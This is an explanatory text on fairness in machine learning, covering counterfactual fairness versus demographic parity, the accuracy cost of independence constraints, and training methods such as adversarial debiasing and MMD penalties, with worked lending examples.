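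### What counterfactual invariance implies about groups

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) generalized the idea beyond demographic attributes. A predictor *f* is counterfactually invariant if *f*(*X*(*a*)) = *f*(*X*(*a*′)), where *X*(*a*) is the input we would have seen if the attribute had been *a*. The paper showed that the consequences of this invariance for groups depend on how the data arise.

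If the inputs affect the outcome, counterfactual invariance can imply score independence. For example, the text of a product review affects how many readers mark it as helpful. Suppose the attribute is whether the review is positive. Book reviews may be more positive than other reviews and get more helpful votes, so the type of product is a common cause of the attribute and the outcome. A counterfactually invariant score is still independent of the attribute, provided the attribute and the outcome do not influence which reviews enter the data.

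If the outcome affects the inputs, as a disease affects an X-ray or a critic's opinion affects the text of a film review, counterfactual invariance implies equalized odds instead. This result assumes that the attribute does not cause the outcome, so it wouldn't cover a disease that sex makes more likely. Selection can also lead to equalized odds when the inputs affect the outcome, but only under two conditions. The attribute and the outcome must have no common cause, and the part of the input that the attribute does not affect must carry all the other information relevant to the outcome.

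*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) describes three settings in which counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a group criterion. It is equivalent to demographic parity when the outcome is measured with error, to equalized odds when the outcome influences who enters the data, and to calibration when the inputs influence who enters the data. A developer who chooses counterfactual fairness therefore still needs assumptions about where the data came from to choose among the group criteria.

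### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are nearly the same. They first showed that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if background factors are independent of the attribute. A counterfactually fair score has the same distribution whichever attribute value we assign to a person, so differences in scores between people must come from background factors. If those factors have the same distribution in both groups, so do the scores.

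They also claimed that anyone can turn a score with demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one. In their proof, they define the score as the background factor *U* and use *U* as the prediction. Changing the attribute in this model does not change *U*, so the prediction stays the same.

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who also co-wrote *Counterfactual Fairness*, accepted the first result for simple causal models but rejected the second. Silva gave a counterexample in which each person has two potential test results, one for each group they might have belonged to, but we observe only the result for their actual group.

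Suppose a person's results in the two groups each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is *ρ*. If the score is the observed result, it has the same distribution in both groups. But for someone who scores *x*, the result in the other group would have mean *ρx* and variance 1 − *ρ*². With a correlation of 0.5, a person who scores 2 would score 1 on average in the other group. The score is counterfactually fair only if *ρ* = 1. Nobody takes the test as a member of both groups, so neither ordinary data nor an experiment can reveal *ρ*.

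The lender's ranks within groups are likewise counterfactually fair only if every applicant would have held the same rank in the other group.

The disagreement is about who gets to choose the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter constructed the model after seeing the score, and acknowledged earlier work showing that their conclusion can fail once the model is fixed. Silva replied that calling a computed number a background factor does not make it a cause of anything. For any nontrivial score with demographic parity, a critic could choose another causal model that fits the data equally well and makes the score unfair. Silva has the better argument, because a claim about what would have happened to someone must be about the process that actually produced their data. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still presents the equivalence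 as established.

In experiments on law school, health care and loan data, Rosenblatt and Witter also reported that two simple methods for equalizing score distributions beat three counterfactual fairness algorithms on fairness, accuracy and speed. Silva objected that one of the three algorithms merely deleted the sensitive attribute, which Kusner and colleagues never proposed as a way to achieve counterfactual fairness, and that the other two might have used incorrect causal models. The experiments are therefore better evidence that counterfactual fairness is hard to implement than that it is the same as demographic parity.

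The result that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity is still useful where its assumptions hold. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves it for a model of graduate admissions in which sex and the other variables have no hidden common cause. Under that model, unequal admission rates show that decisions are not counterfactually fair. Under a different model, *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) derives demographic parity only among people who share the value of a further variable, so groups can still differ overall.

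### What would it mean to change someone's sex or race?

To apply counterfactual fairness, a developer must decide what else would change if the sensitive attribute were different. Parikh and colleagues note that changing a patient's sex in a medical image could also change anatomy, physiology and the way a disease appears. Changing only the attribute label is no different from deleting it, but changing everything that tends to differ between men and women may leave little of the original patient.

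Some philosophers doubt that such questions always have answers. Rosenblatt and Witter cite an argument by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart that counterfactual fairness may need an incoherent theory of social categories. Race affects people through their families, neighborhoods and treatment by others, so it is unclear what person we should imagine when we change someone's race. Kusner and colleagues responded to this kind of objection by treating race as shorthand for many more specific causes. For example, researchers can change the names on job applications and measure how employers respond to perceived race. Such experiments show that parts of the concept have measurable effects, but they do not show what an applicant's life would have been like had they been born into another group.

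Even a well-defined change can have several plausible consequences. Silva discusses an example by Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic about a law school applicant whose disability halves the time available for study. The applicant's exam result is average among applicants with the disability. Under one causal model, the result would also have been average without the disability. But reaching law school despite the disability may indicate exceptional ability, in which case the applicant would have done much better without it. Silva suggests assuming that the disability never improves anyone's result and basing the score on both potential results, with and without the disability. Among applicants with equal observed results, those with the disability then score at least as high as those without it.

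Observed data may be compatible with all of these assumptions. Álvarez (2026) points out in *Implementing Causal Perception* that two assessors with different causal models can disagree about whether the same criterion holds. Kusner and colleagues proposed requiring approximate fairness under several competing models at once. This reduces dependence on any single model, but each additional model can further restrict the information the score may use.

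## What is the least accuracy that independence can cost?

When base rates differ between groups, a perfect classifier violates demographic parity, so parity rules out perfect accuracy. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, derived from this a lower bound on error that depends only on the two base rates. The bound holds for every training method, but it is often too weak to show that a real model must lose accuracy. Anyone who knows each person's true probability of the outcome can calculate the smallest possible loss exactly, and that loss can be substantial even when the bound is consistent with no loss.

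### A bound from base rates alone

Let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the base rates of two groups and *e*₀ and *e*₁ the classifier's error rates in them. Zhao and Gordon's theorem states that under demographic parity

*e*₀ + *e*₁ ≥ |*p*₀ − *p*₁|.

The proof takes four steps, given here for a lender with approval rate *q* in both groups.

1. Within a group, let *m* be the share of people who would repay but whom the lender refuses, and *f* the share who would default but whom it approves. The group's error rate is *m* + *f*.
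2. The approval rate is *q* = *p* − *m* + *f*, so |*p* − *q*| = |*m* − *f*|, which is at most *m* + *f*. A group's error rate is therefore at least the distance between its base rate and its approval rate.
3. Adding up the two groups gives *e*₀ + *e*₁ ≥ |*p*₀ − *q*| + |*q* − *p*₁|.
4. Going from *p*₀ to *p*₁ by way of *q* is at least as long as going directly, so the right-hand side is at least |*p*₀ − *p*₁|.

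A lender with perfect foresight can reach the bound. If 60 percent of Group 1 and 40 percent of Group 2 would repay, it could approve 50 people in each group of 100 by refusing 10 repayers in Group 1 and approving 10 defaulters in Group 2. The error rate in each group is then 0.1, and the two rates sum to 0.2, the difference in base rates.

The bound is loose when a lender makes both types of mistake in the same group, because wrong approvals and wrong denials offset each other in the approval rate but both add to the error rate. The demographic parity rule for the original lender, who has only three score values, misclassifies 36 percent of Group 1 and 24 percent of Group 2. These error rates sum to 0.6, three times the bound.

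If the approval rates *q*₀ and *q*₁ differ, the path from *p*₀ to *p*₁ has an extra leg between them, and the bound becomes

*e*₀ + *e*₁ ≥ |*p*₀ − *p*₁| − |*q*₀ − *q*₁|.

Each point of demographic parity gap that remains therefore lowers the bound by one point. For a representation, Zhao and Gordon instead subtract the total variation distance between the groups' representations, which is the largest difference in how often they fall into any one set. No classifier built on the representation can have a gap larger than this distance, so the bound holds for all of them.

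### What the bound implies for Adult

In Zhao and Gordon's version of the Adult data, 31.0 percent of men and 11.3 percent of women earned more than $50,000. Under exact parity, the error rates for men and women must sum to at least 0.197. But the unconstrained neural network already misclassified roughly 19.5 percent of men and 8 percent of women, a total of 0.275. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out equalizing the rates of positive predictions on Adult without losing any accuracy.

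The approximate version adds nothing here. The unconstrained model had a gap of 0.189, so its errors only had to sum to 0.008.

The theorem does limit how accurate a model that satisfies parity can be. Women made up 32.7 percent of the sample, so the overall error rate under parity is at least 0.327 × 0.197, or 6.4 percent, however rich the data. A future model with 97 percent accuracy would have to lose accuracy to satisfy parity. The unconstrained network's error rate, 15.7 percent, is far above that minimum. The theorem doesn't explain why Zhao and Gordon's adversarially trained networks lost accuracy on Adult, because it compares them with a perfect classifier, which nobody has.

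The bound also does not depend on group size. A classifier can have a low overall error rate while making many mistakes about a small minority, and the theorem guarantees only that at least one group has an error rate of half the difference in base rates or more.

### Comparing with the best unconstrained classifier

A more useful baseline is the lowest error that any predictor can achieve with the available inputs. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) defines the "price for fairness" as the lowest error of any fair predictor minus this baseline.

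For classification, let *η* be a person's probability of a positive outcome given everything the classifier may use. The most accurate rule approves people with *η* above 1/2. Reversing the decision about someone raises the expected number of errors by |2*η* − 1|, which is nothing for a coin toss and almost one for a near-certain case. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, proved that the least cost of a fairness constraint is the average of such terms over the people whose decisions change. (Their version also lets one type of mistake count for more than the other.)

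This accounts exactly for the original lender's loss of accuracy. Refusing the 40 people in Group 1 who score 0.6 reduces the number of correct decisions by an average of 0.2 per person, or 8 out of 200 in total, so accuracy falls from 74 to 70 percent.

When the classifier can use the attribute, the best rule has one threshold per group. If *π* is a group's share of the population, the thresholds are

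- 1/2 + *λ*/(2*π*) in the group with the higher approval rate
- 1/2 − *λ*/(2*π*) in the other group

The number *λ* is the accuracy lost per unit of gap closed by the last decision to change. With continuous scores, *λ* must be the same in both groups at the best solution. Otherwise, the lender could lose less accuracy by reversing fewer decisions in one group and more in the other. The threshold moves further in the smaller group because each decision there changes the group's approval rate more. For the original lender, *λ* is 0.1 (4 points of accuracy for 40 points of gap), so the thresholds are 0.6 and 0.4. Applicants in Group 1 who score 0.6 are on the threshold, and the lender must refuse them all to reach parity.

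Menon and Williamson also proved that when fairness is measured by the gap in approval rates, the accuracy lost is a convex function of how much the gap is reduced, so closing the last points of the gap loses at least as much accuracy per point as closing the first. If scores vary continuously, the first decisions to change are for people with *η* close to 1/2, and changing them loses almost no accuracy. Parity requires no loss of accuracy if the best unconstrained classifier already satisfies it. That is more likely when the inputs reveal little about group membership, or when the people whose group is easy to guess are not concentrated on one side of the threshold.

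Making the whole score independent loses no more accuracy than requiring equal approval rates, provided the lender uses the best threshold. The optimal parity rule approves the same top share of each group, and a lender can do the same by applying one threshold to within-group ranks. Independence does make the scores worse estimates of probability, but accuracy at one threshold doesn't measure that.

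Del Barrio and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no one had found a lower bound on the accuracy lost to full parity, because classification allows so many relationships between inputs and labels. Menon and Williamson's formula gives the exact accuracy loss, but requires knowing the probabilities. Recent work tries to estimate the loss from data. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) expresses the two thresholds in log-odds and picks the smallest shift that brings the gap within a chosen tolerance.

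In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) estimate the least error at any tolerance using only each person's probability and group. They estimate the thresholds on part of the sample and the error and the gap on the rest, and they search for the *λ* that produces the desired gap. On Adult, with probabilities from a logistic regression, the estimated curve lay below the error of every fairness method they compared with it.

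The curve is therefore a good test of whether a fairness method loses more accuracy than necessary. It is less convincing as a limit on what any method could achieve on the Adult dataset, because a better model than logistic regression would produce different probabilities and perhaps a lower curve. The statistical guarantees for the estimated thresholds assume that the probabilities are correct.

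### The price in squared error

The cost has a simpler formula for scores. Suppose the ideal score *f* is each person's true probability of the outcome. The expected squared error of any other score *g* is the error of *f* plus the average of (*f* − *g*)², so the task is to find an independent score as close to *f* as possible. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) solves this problem for predictors that can use the attribute.

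Their solution matches people by rank. To score someone at the 70th percentile of Group 1, we look up the ideal score at the 70th percentile of each group and average the two, weighted by group size. Everyone at that percentile gets the result, whichever group they belong to. The common distribution this produces is the Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average of the groups' distributions. With two groups that make up shares *π*₁ and *π*₂ of the population, the added squared error is

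*π*₁*π*₂ × (average squared gap between the groups' scores at the same rank).

This holds because the weighted mean of two numbers is the single replacement with the least weighted squared error, and that error is *π*₁*π*₂ times their squared difference. The square root of the average squared difference is the Wasserstein-2 distance between the groups.

If two equally large groups have ideal scores whose distributions have the same shape but average 0.3 and 0.5, the gap between them is 0.2 at every rank. The best independent score raises everyone in the first group by 0.1 and lowers everyone in the second by 0.1, which adds 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01 to the squared error. Knowing only a person's group would reduce the squared error by the same amount, from 0.24 when predicting 0.4 for everybody to 0.23 when predicting each group's own base rate.

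Smaller groups lose more accuracy. If the group with the lower average made up 10 percent of the population, the total loss of accuracy would fall to 0.09 × 0.2² = 0.0036, but that group's scores would each be off by 0.18 and everyone else's by 0.02.

For the original lender, the gap varies by rank:

| Rank within group | Group 1 score | Group 2 score | Gap | Best independent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
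| 1–20 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 21–40 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 41–80 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 81–100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The average squared gap is 0.072, so independence adds 0.018 to a squared error of 0.184. Predicting 0.5 for everyone would give an error of 0.25, so the lender loses about a quarter of its score's improvement over that baseline. (A lottery again breaks ties, here to decide which Group 1 applicants move from 0.8 to 0.7.) A threshold of 0.5 on the new score approves 40 people in each group and is correct 70 percent of the time, the highest accuracy possible under parity.

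*Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) splits the accuracy loss for linear models with normally distributed inputs into two parts: the variance of the group averages and the variance of the groups' standard deviations. In the example with averages of 0.3 and 0.5, the first part is 0.01 and the second is zero because the standard deviations are equal. If they were 0.1 and 0.2, the second part would add 0.0025. Weak demographic parity avoids the second part because it equalizes only the averages.

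Requiring less than full independence reduces the accuracy loss. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) allows the groups' distributions to differ by a tolerance *ε*. If the tolerance applies to the Wasserstein-2 distance, the best solution shrinks all gaps by the same factor, and the loss in the example with equal groups is 0.25 × (0.2 − *ε*)². Tolerating half the original distance therefore cuts the loss by three quarters, from 0.01 to 0.0025.

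A limit on the largest gap instead reduces any gap above the limit to the limit itself. Limiting the lender's gaps to 0.2 would change only ranks 41 to 80 and reduce accuracy by 0.004. A limit on the average gap subtracts the same amount from every gap and eliminates any gap smaller than that amount. For the lender, limiting the average to 0.08 would eliminate the gap at ranks 21 to 40, halve the one below it and reduce accuracy by 0.006.

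*Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) requires the groups to have identical score distributions only above a chosen score, which is enough if the lender never uses a lower threshold. With the cutoff at 0.5, applicants ranked 41 to 80 in Group 1 drop only to 0.5, and their counterparts in Group 2 keep their scores of 0.2. The loss in accuracy is 0.004 instead of 0.018.

### Why an independent model may count group membership against people

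*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) uses a simulation to show how a model can use the attribute to produce an independent score. Each person belongs to a group *r*, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A hidden trait *v* has a normal distribution with mean *r* and variance 1. Two noisy measurements of the trait, *u* and *w*, each have mean *v* and variance 1. The outcome is positive if *w* is above zero, and the model predicts it from *u* and *r* alone.

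An ordinary logistic regression learned a score that increases with 0.7*u* + 0.7*r*. The positive weight on *r* improves accuracy because the best estimate of the hidden trait, given *u* and *r*, is their average. The most accurate rule is therefore to predict a positive outcome when *u* + *r* > 0.

When Zhang and colleagues trained the model for demographic parity, its score became 0.6*u* − 0.6*r* + 0.6, so it predicts a positive outcome when *u* − *r* > −1. The weight on *r* is now negative because *u* is 1 higher on average in the group with *r* = 1. Subtracting *r* removes this difference, and *u* − *r* has mean 0 and variance 2 in both groups. Of two people with the same *u* but different *r*, the one with *r* = 1 is more likely to have a positive outcome but now gets the lower score.

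The accuracy of these rules follows from the correlation of 1/2 between *u* and *w* within each group. For *r* = 0, for example, *u* and *w* have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(1/2)/π, or two thirds. The table also includes two rules that do not use *r*.

| Rule | Positive predictions (*r* = 0 / *r* = 1) | Accuracy (*r* = 0 / *r* = 1) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u* + *r* > 0 | 50% / 92% | 66.7% / 77.6% | 72.1% |
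| *u* > −0.39, the best rule without *r* | 61% / 84% | 66.0% / 76.7% | 71.3% |
| *u* − *r* > −1 | 76% / 76% | 62.7% / 74.7% | 68.7% |
| Positive for everyone | 100% / 100% | 50.0% / 76.0% | 63.0% |

Parity lowers accuracy by about three and a half points here, and no other rule with parity could be more accurate. At the cutoffs of the rule *u* − *r* > −1, the chance of a positive outcome is 34 percent in one group and 66 percent in the other. These are equally far from 50 percent, as the formula for the best thresholds requires when the groups are the same size.

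Zhao and Gordon's bound would not have predicted the loss. The two groups' base rates are 50 and 76 percent, so the bound requires their error rates to sum to at least 0.26, but the error rates of the most accurate rule already sum to 0.56.

### Hiding the attribute can raise the price

Subtracting points for group membership may be illegal, or at least hard to defend. Many developers therefore use the attribute during training but withhold it from the finished model. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call such methods disparate learning processes. They proved that at the same approval rates, a model built this way is never more accurate than one that openly applies a different threshold to each group.

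If a lender must approve a given share of each group, it makes the fewest mistakes by approving the applicants in each group who are most likely to repay. Any other rule with the same approval rates replaces some of them with people who are less likely to repay. A model without access to the attribute generally has to make such replacements, because it can favor a group only by favoring inputs that are common in that group.

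In Zhang's simulation, hiding *r* increases the accuracy lost to parity from about 3.5 points to 9. Without *r*, a threshold on *u* gives equal rates only if it approves everyone or no one. More complicated rules based on *u* can also equalize the rates, but none is noticeably more accurate than predicting a positive outcome for everyone.

A linear model with more inputs has more ways to achieve parity. *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions* (2025) shows that when groups have different average inputs, parity requires weights orthogonal to the difference between those averages, so that the differences across inputs cancel in the score. Parity preserves accuracy only if the most accurate weights already meet this condition.

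Lipton and colleagues illustrate the side effects with simulated hiring data. Past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. The data also recorded hair length, which did not affect hiring but was greater among women. An unconstrained model was 96 percent accurate and hired women at 26 percent of the rate for men. A disparate learning process raised that ratio to 105 percent by favoring long hair, and accuracy fell to 74 percent. It rejected several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience whom the unconstrained model would have hired, and it helped some long-haired men.

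Most of the 22-point loss in this example, however, comes from requiring equal hiring rates rather than from hiding the attribute. The formulas behind the simulation imply that employers hired roughly 55 percent of men and 15 percent of women. By Zhao and Gordon's theorem, no rule with equal hiring rates could have been more than about 80 percent accurate. At least 16 of the 22 points therefore come from the parity requirement, and at most 6 from hiding sex. The bound is informative here because the unconstrained model was nearly perfect.

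Lipton and colleagues also compared the same disparate learning process with group-specific thresholds on five public data sets. The ratio in the table is the rate of positive predictions in the protected group divided by the rate in the other group, so 100 percent is parity. The last column shows the ratio that group-specific thresholds reached when their accuracy matched that of the model with the hidden attribute.

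| Data set (attribute) | Unconstrained: accuracy, ratio | Attribute hidden: accuracy, ratio | Separate thresholds: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income (sex) | 85%, 31% | 85%, 29% | 53% |
| Bank marketing (marital status) | 89%, 82% | 89%, 102% | 100% |
| Credit default (sex) | 82%, 88% | 74%, 85% | 100% |
| Employee attrition (marital status) | 87%, 65% | 86%, 69% | 100% |
| Customer attrition (marital status) | 80%, 49% | 79%, 84% | 100% |

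Some of the difference comes from the method rather than from hiding the attribute. On credit default, the method lowered both accuracy and the ratio. The theorem is better evidence for the general point than the table. Still, the Adult result fits the convex cost curve, because thresholds raised the ratio from 31 to 53 percent while accuracy stayed the same to the nearest point.

If the other inputs reveal the attribute completely, hiding it does not reduce accuracy, because a flexible model can reconstruct it and apply a separate threshold to each group. A ban on using the attribute therefore increases the accuracy lost to parity most when the other inputs are weak predictors of group membership but still lead to unequal approval rates. Lipton and colleagues argue that a model that reconstructs the attribute deserves as much legal suspicion as one that uses it directly.

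All of these calculations of lost accuracy assume that the recorded outcomes are correct, which is doubtful where past discrimination shaped them. They also assume accurate probabilities for every group, which Lipton and colleagues acknowledge can be hard to estimate from small or unrepresentative samples.

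## How is a model trained to produce an independent score?

A developer can penalize dependence on the sensitive attribute during training, or adjust the scores afterwards. The training methods differ mainly in how they measure dependence. Adversarial debiasing uses a second model that predicts the attribute, kernel penalties compare the groups with a formula, and normalizing flows use probability densities.

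### How the methods developed

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, introduced the idea of learning a representation that hides group membership. Their model has a set of prototypes, which are points in the same space as people's data. It assigns each person to every prototype with a probability that falls with distance, and the person's score is the average of the prototypes' scores, weighted by those probabilities. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three quantities:

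- the difference between the groups' average probabilities for each prototype
- the error in reconstructing the original data
- the error in predicting the outcome

If the first quantity is zero, the groups' average scores must match, but their distributions can still differ. Suppose one prototype scores 0 and the other 1. If everyone in Group 1 belongs half to each, they all score 0.5. If half of Group 2 belongs wholly to the first prototype and the other half wholly to the second, half score 0 and half score 1. Both groups average 0.5, but a threshold of 0.7 approves half of Group 2 and nobody in Group 1.

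*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) replaced this comparison of averages with an adversary, a neural network that predicts the attribute from the representation. Edwards and Storkey traced the idea of training against a predictor to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work, but took their inspiration from domain adaptation, where developers want a model trained on one kind of data to work on another.

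Domain adaptation also supplied a convenient way to train against an adversary. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, and training normally moves a model's weights the opposite way. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) inserted a gradient reversal layer between the representation and the adversary. The layer leaves the representation unchanged when the model makes a prediction, but multiplies gradients by −*λ* as they travel back through the network. Training therefore adjusts the adversary's weights to improve its guesses, and adjusts the layers that compute the representation to worsen them. Without the reversal, training would make the groups easier to tell apart. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the same layer with a multiplier of −1.

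Particle physicists similarly needed classifiers whose scores did not depend on poorly known experimental conditions. Statisticians call a quantity with this property a pivot. In *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016) trained an adversary that received only the classifier's score and could handle continuous attributes as well as groups. *Dealing with Nuisance Parameters using Machine Learning in High Energy Physics* (2020) credits them with the first such use of adversarial networks in particle physics.

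Two adversarial methods for fairness appeared in 2018. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, by Madras, Creager and colleagues, applied the adversary to the representation, so that a data owner could sell the representation to companies without knowing their aims. Zhang and colleagues applied the adversary to the score and called the method adversarial debiasing.

### One step of adversarial debiasing

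The predictor has weights *W* and a prediction loss *L*ₚ, and it may use the attribute as an input. The adversary has weights *U* and a loss *L*ₐ for predicting the attribute, and its only input is the score. It receives the score instead of the yes-or-no decision because a threshold has no useful gradient.

Each training step has three parts:

1. The predictor scores a batch of people, and the adversary estimates each person's group from the score.
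2. The algorithm changes *U* to lower *L*ₐ.
3. The algorithm changes *W* in the direction opposite to

∇*L*ₚ − proj(∇*L*ₚ) − *α*∇*L*ₐ

Both gradients are with respect to *W*, and proj(∇*L*ₚ) is the part of ∇*L*ₚ that lies along ∇*L*ₐ. The first term lowers the prediction loss. The second removes from that step any movement that would affect the adversary's loss. The third raises the adversary's loss, and the weight *α* sets how strongly.

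Suppose the predictor has only two weights, with ∇*L*ₚ = (2, 1), ∇*L*ₐ = (1, 0) and *α* = 0.25. The projection is then (2, 0). The table shows how much each loss changes per unit of step size when the step is small.

| Terms used | Change in prediction loss | Change in adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|
| First only | −5 | −2 |
| First and third | −4.5 | −1.75 |
| First and second | −1 | 0 |
| All three | −0.5 | +0.25 |

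With only the first and third terms, the predictor still makes the adversary's task easier, and *α* would have to exceed 2 to reverse this. In theory, the first two terms alone keep the adversary's loss constant, but each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradients, so Zhang and colleagues expected some information about the attribute to leak into the score.

The projection can also remove useful movement. If ∇*L*ₚ were (−2, 1), lowering the prediction loss would also raise the adversary's loss, which is what the developer wants. The second term would remove the part of the step that raises the adversary's loss, and only the third would restore some of it. Gradient reversal and the method of Louppe and colleagues have no projection. They minimize *L*ₚ − *λL*ₐ, where *λ* has the role of *α*.

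Neither weight corresponds to a particular demographic parity gap, so a developer has to try several values and measure the results. Zhang and colleagues found that training with a constant *α* could settle on a poor solution. They increased *α* with the square root of the number of steps and made the step size inversely proportional to the number of steps, so that the product of the two still approached zero. They also warned that bad settings make training diverge quickly.

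### Switching the target to equalized odds

If the adversary also receives the true outcome, the same algorithm aims for equalized odds instead of demographic parity.

A lender with perfect foresight gives a score of 1 to the 60 people in Group 1 and the 40 in Group 2 who will repay, and 0 to everyone else. An adversary that sees only this score can guess Group 1 for repayers and Group 2 for defaulters, and is right 60 percent of the time instead of 50. Training therefore pushes the lender away from perfect prediction. But an adversary that already knows who will repay is right 60 percent of the time without the score. Seeing the score doesn't improve its guesses, so training doesn't push the lender to change it.

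When an adversary is given the outcome, the score helps it predict a person's group only if the groups' scores differ among repayers or among defaulters. If the developer trains the adversary on repayers alone, only the true positive rates have to match. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) uses two adversaries, one for each outcome, and gives errors on the rarer outcome as much total weight as errors on the common one. The developer discards the adversaries after training, so none of these versions needs the outcome once the model is in use.

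### What the guarantee requires

The argument for adversarial debiasing uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Let *H*(*A*) be the uncertainty about a person's group before seeing the score *S*, and *H*(*A* | *S*) the average uncertainty afterwards. *H*(*A* | *S*) is never greater than *H*(*A*), and the two are equal only if the score is independent of the group. An optimal adversary trained with the usual logarithmic loss has a loss of *H*(*A* | *S*), so if its loss is *H*(*A*), the score is independent of the group. For equalized odds, the corresponding condition is *H*(*A* | *S*, *Y*) = *H*(*A* | *Y*).

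For the lender with 200 applicants, *H*(*A*) is 1 bit because the groups are the same size. Two thirds of the people who score 0.8 or 0.6 belong to Group 1, and three quarters of those who score 0.2 belong to Group 2. The optimal adversary's loss is therefore about 0.88 bits, and training would have to raise it by 0.12 bits to make the score independent of group.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that once training converges, the score does not help the adversary predict the sensitive attribute. The proof assumes that some setting of the predictor's weights gives everyone the same score, and that the adversary's loss is convex in *U* and concave in *W*. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, and the same holds for the maxima of a concave function. They acknowledged that most neural network applications do not satisfy these assumptions.

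- **Convexity in the adversary's weights** holds if the adversary is a logistic regression, but generally fails if it has hidden layers.
- **Concavity in the predictor's weights** fails for neural networks and even for much simpler models. If the score is a weighted sum of the inputs and the adversary is a logistic regression, the adversary's loss is convex in *W*, the opposite of what the proof needs.
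- **Convergence** is an assumption of the theorem, not a conclusion. Louppe and colleagues likewise left it unproven for an adversary that takes only a limited number of steps between the predictor's updates.
- **An optimal adversary** is a further requirement for turning the adversary's failure into independence. A small network may fail because it is too simple, and a large one because training stopped early.

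The first and last requirements are hard to satisfy together. A logistic regression adversary is easy to train, but if its only input is the score, it detects only a difference in averages between the groups. In the prototype example, where Group 1 scores 0.5 and Group 2 scores 0 or 1, it would do no better than guessing. A more flexible adversary would identify the group perfectly, but its loss may not be convex.

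Edwards and Storkey also noted that if the adversary is too good, the gradients that reach the representation become weak, and if it is too poor, the gradients carry no useful information. They tried pausing the adversary's updates when its accuracy rose above a limit such as 90 percent, and pausing updates to the rest of the model when that accuracy fell below a limit such as 60 percent. This sometimes helped. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) uses dampening to stabilize the interaction between the adversary and the rest of the model, but warns that a stronger model may recover what a weak adversary missed.

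How serious this is depends on whether the adversary sees the score or the representation. A developer can check a single score without an adversary, by comparing the two groups' score distributions on new data. A representation may have hundreds of dimensions, which rules out such a simple comparison. But an adversary applied to the representation also protects against gaps in later classifiers. Madras and colleagues proved that the optimal adversary's advantage limits the demographic parity gap of every classifier that uses the representation, because any classifier with a gap can itself serve as an adversary.

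The optimal adversary's advantage is Δ, the total variation distance in Zhao and Gordon's bound. When the groups are equally large, the best adversary's accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2. The original lender's scores have a Δ of 0.4, so the best adversary is right 70 percent of the time. The adversary found in training may be worse than the best one, so its advantage is only a lower bound on Δ. Guaranteeing that the scores are close to independent requires an upper bound.

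### Penalizing dependence with a formula

A developer can avoid the contest between two models by adding a direct measure of dependence to the prediction loss. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a kernel *k*, a function that measures how similar two scores or representations are. The penalty is

average *k* within Group 1 + average *k* within Group 2 − 2 × average *k* between the groups.

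If the groups have the same distribution, people are on average as similar to members of the other group as to members of their own, and the penalty is zero.

In the earlier example, the four people in one group score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the four in the other score 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.65. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−10(*s* − *s*′)²), two identical scores have a similarity of 1, and scores 0.4 apart have a similarity of 0.2. The average similarity is 0.555 within the first group, 0.560 within the second and 0.543 between them. The penalty is 0.555 + 0.560 − 2 × 0.543, or about 0.03. Because the penalty changes smoothly with the scores, training can lower it by ordinary gradient descent.

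The choice of kernel determines which differences the penalty detects. If *k* is the product of two scores, the penalty is the squared difference between the group averages, so it would miss the difference in the prototype example. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, the penalty is zero only if the two groups have the same score distribution. But training uses finite batches, and the formula counts each person as perfectly similar to themselves, so in a small batch the penalty is positive even when both groups come from the same distribution.

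Louizos and colleagues applied the penalty to an autoencoder, a model that compresses data into a representation and then reconstructs the data from it. They gave the attribute to the part that reconstructs the data, so the representation did not need to contain it. However, when the outcome correlates with the attribute, training the representation to predict the outcome can bring back information about the attribute, which the penalty counteracts. Comparing all pairs in a batch is slow, so they approximated the kernel with 500 random features and compared the groups' averages on those features.

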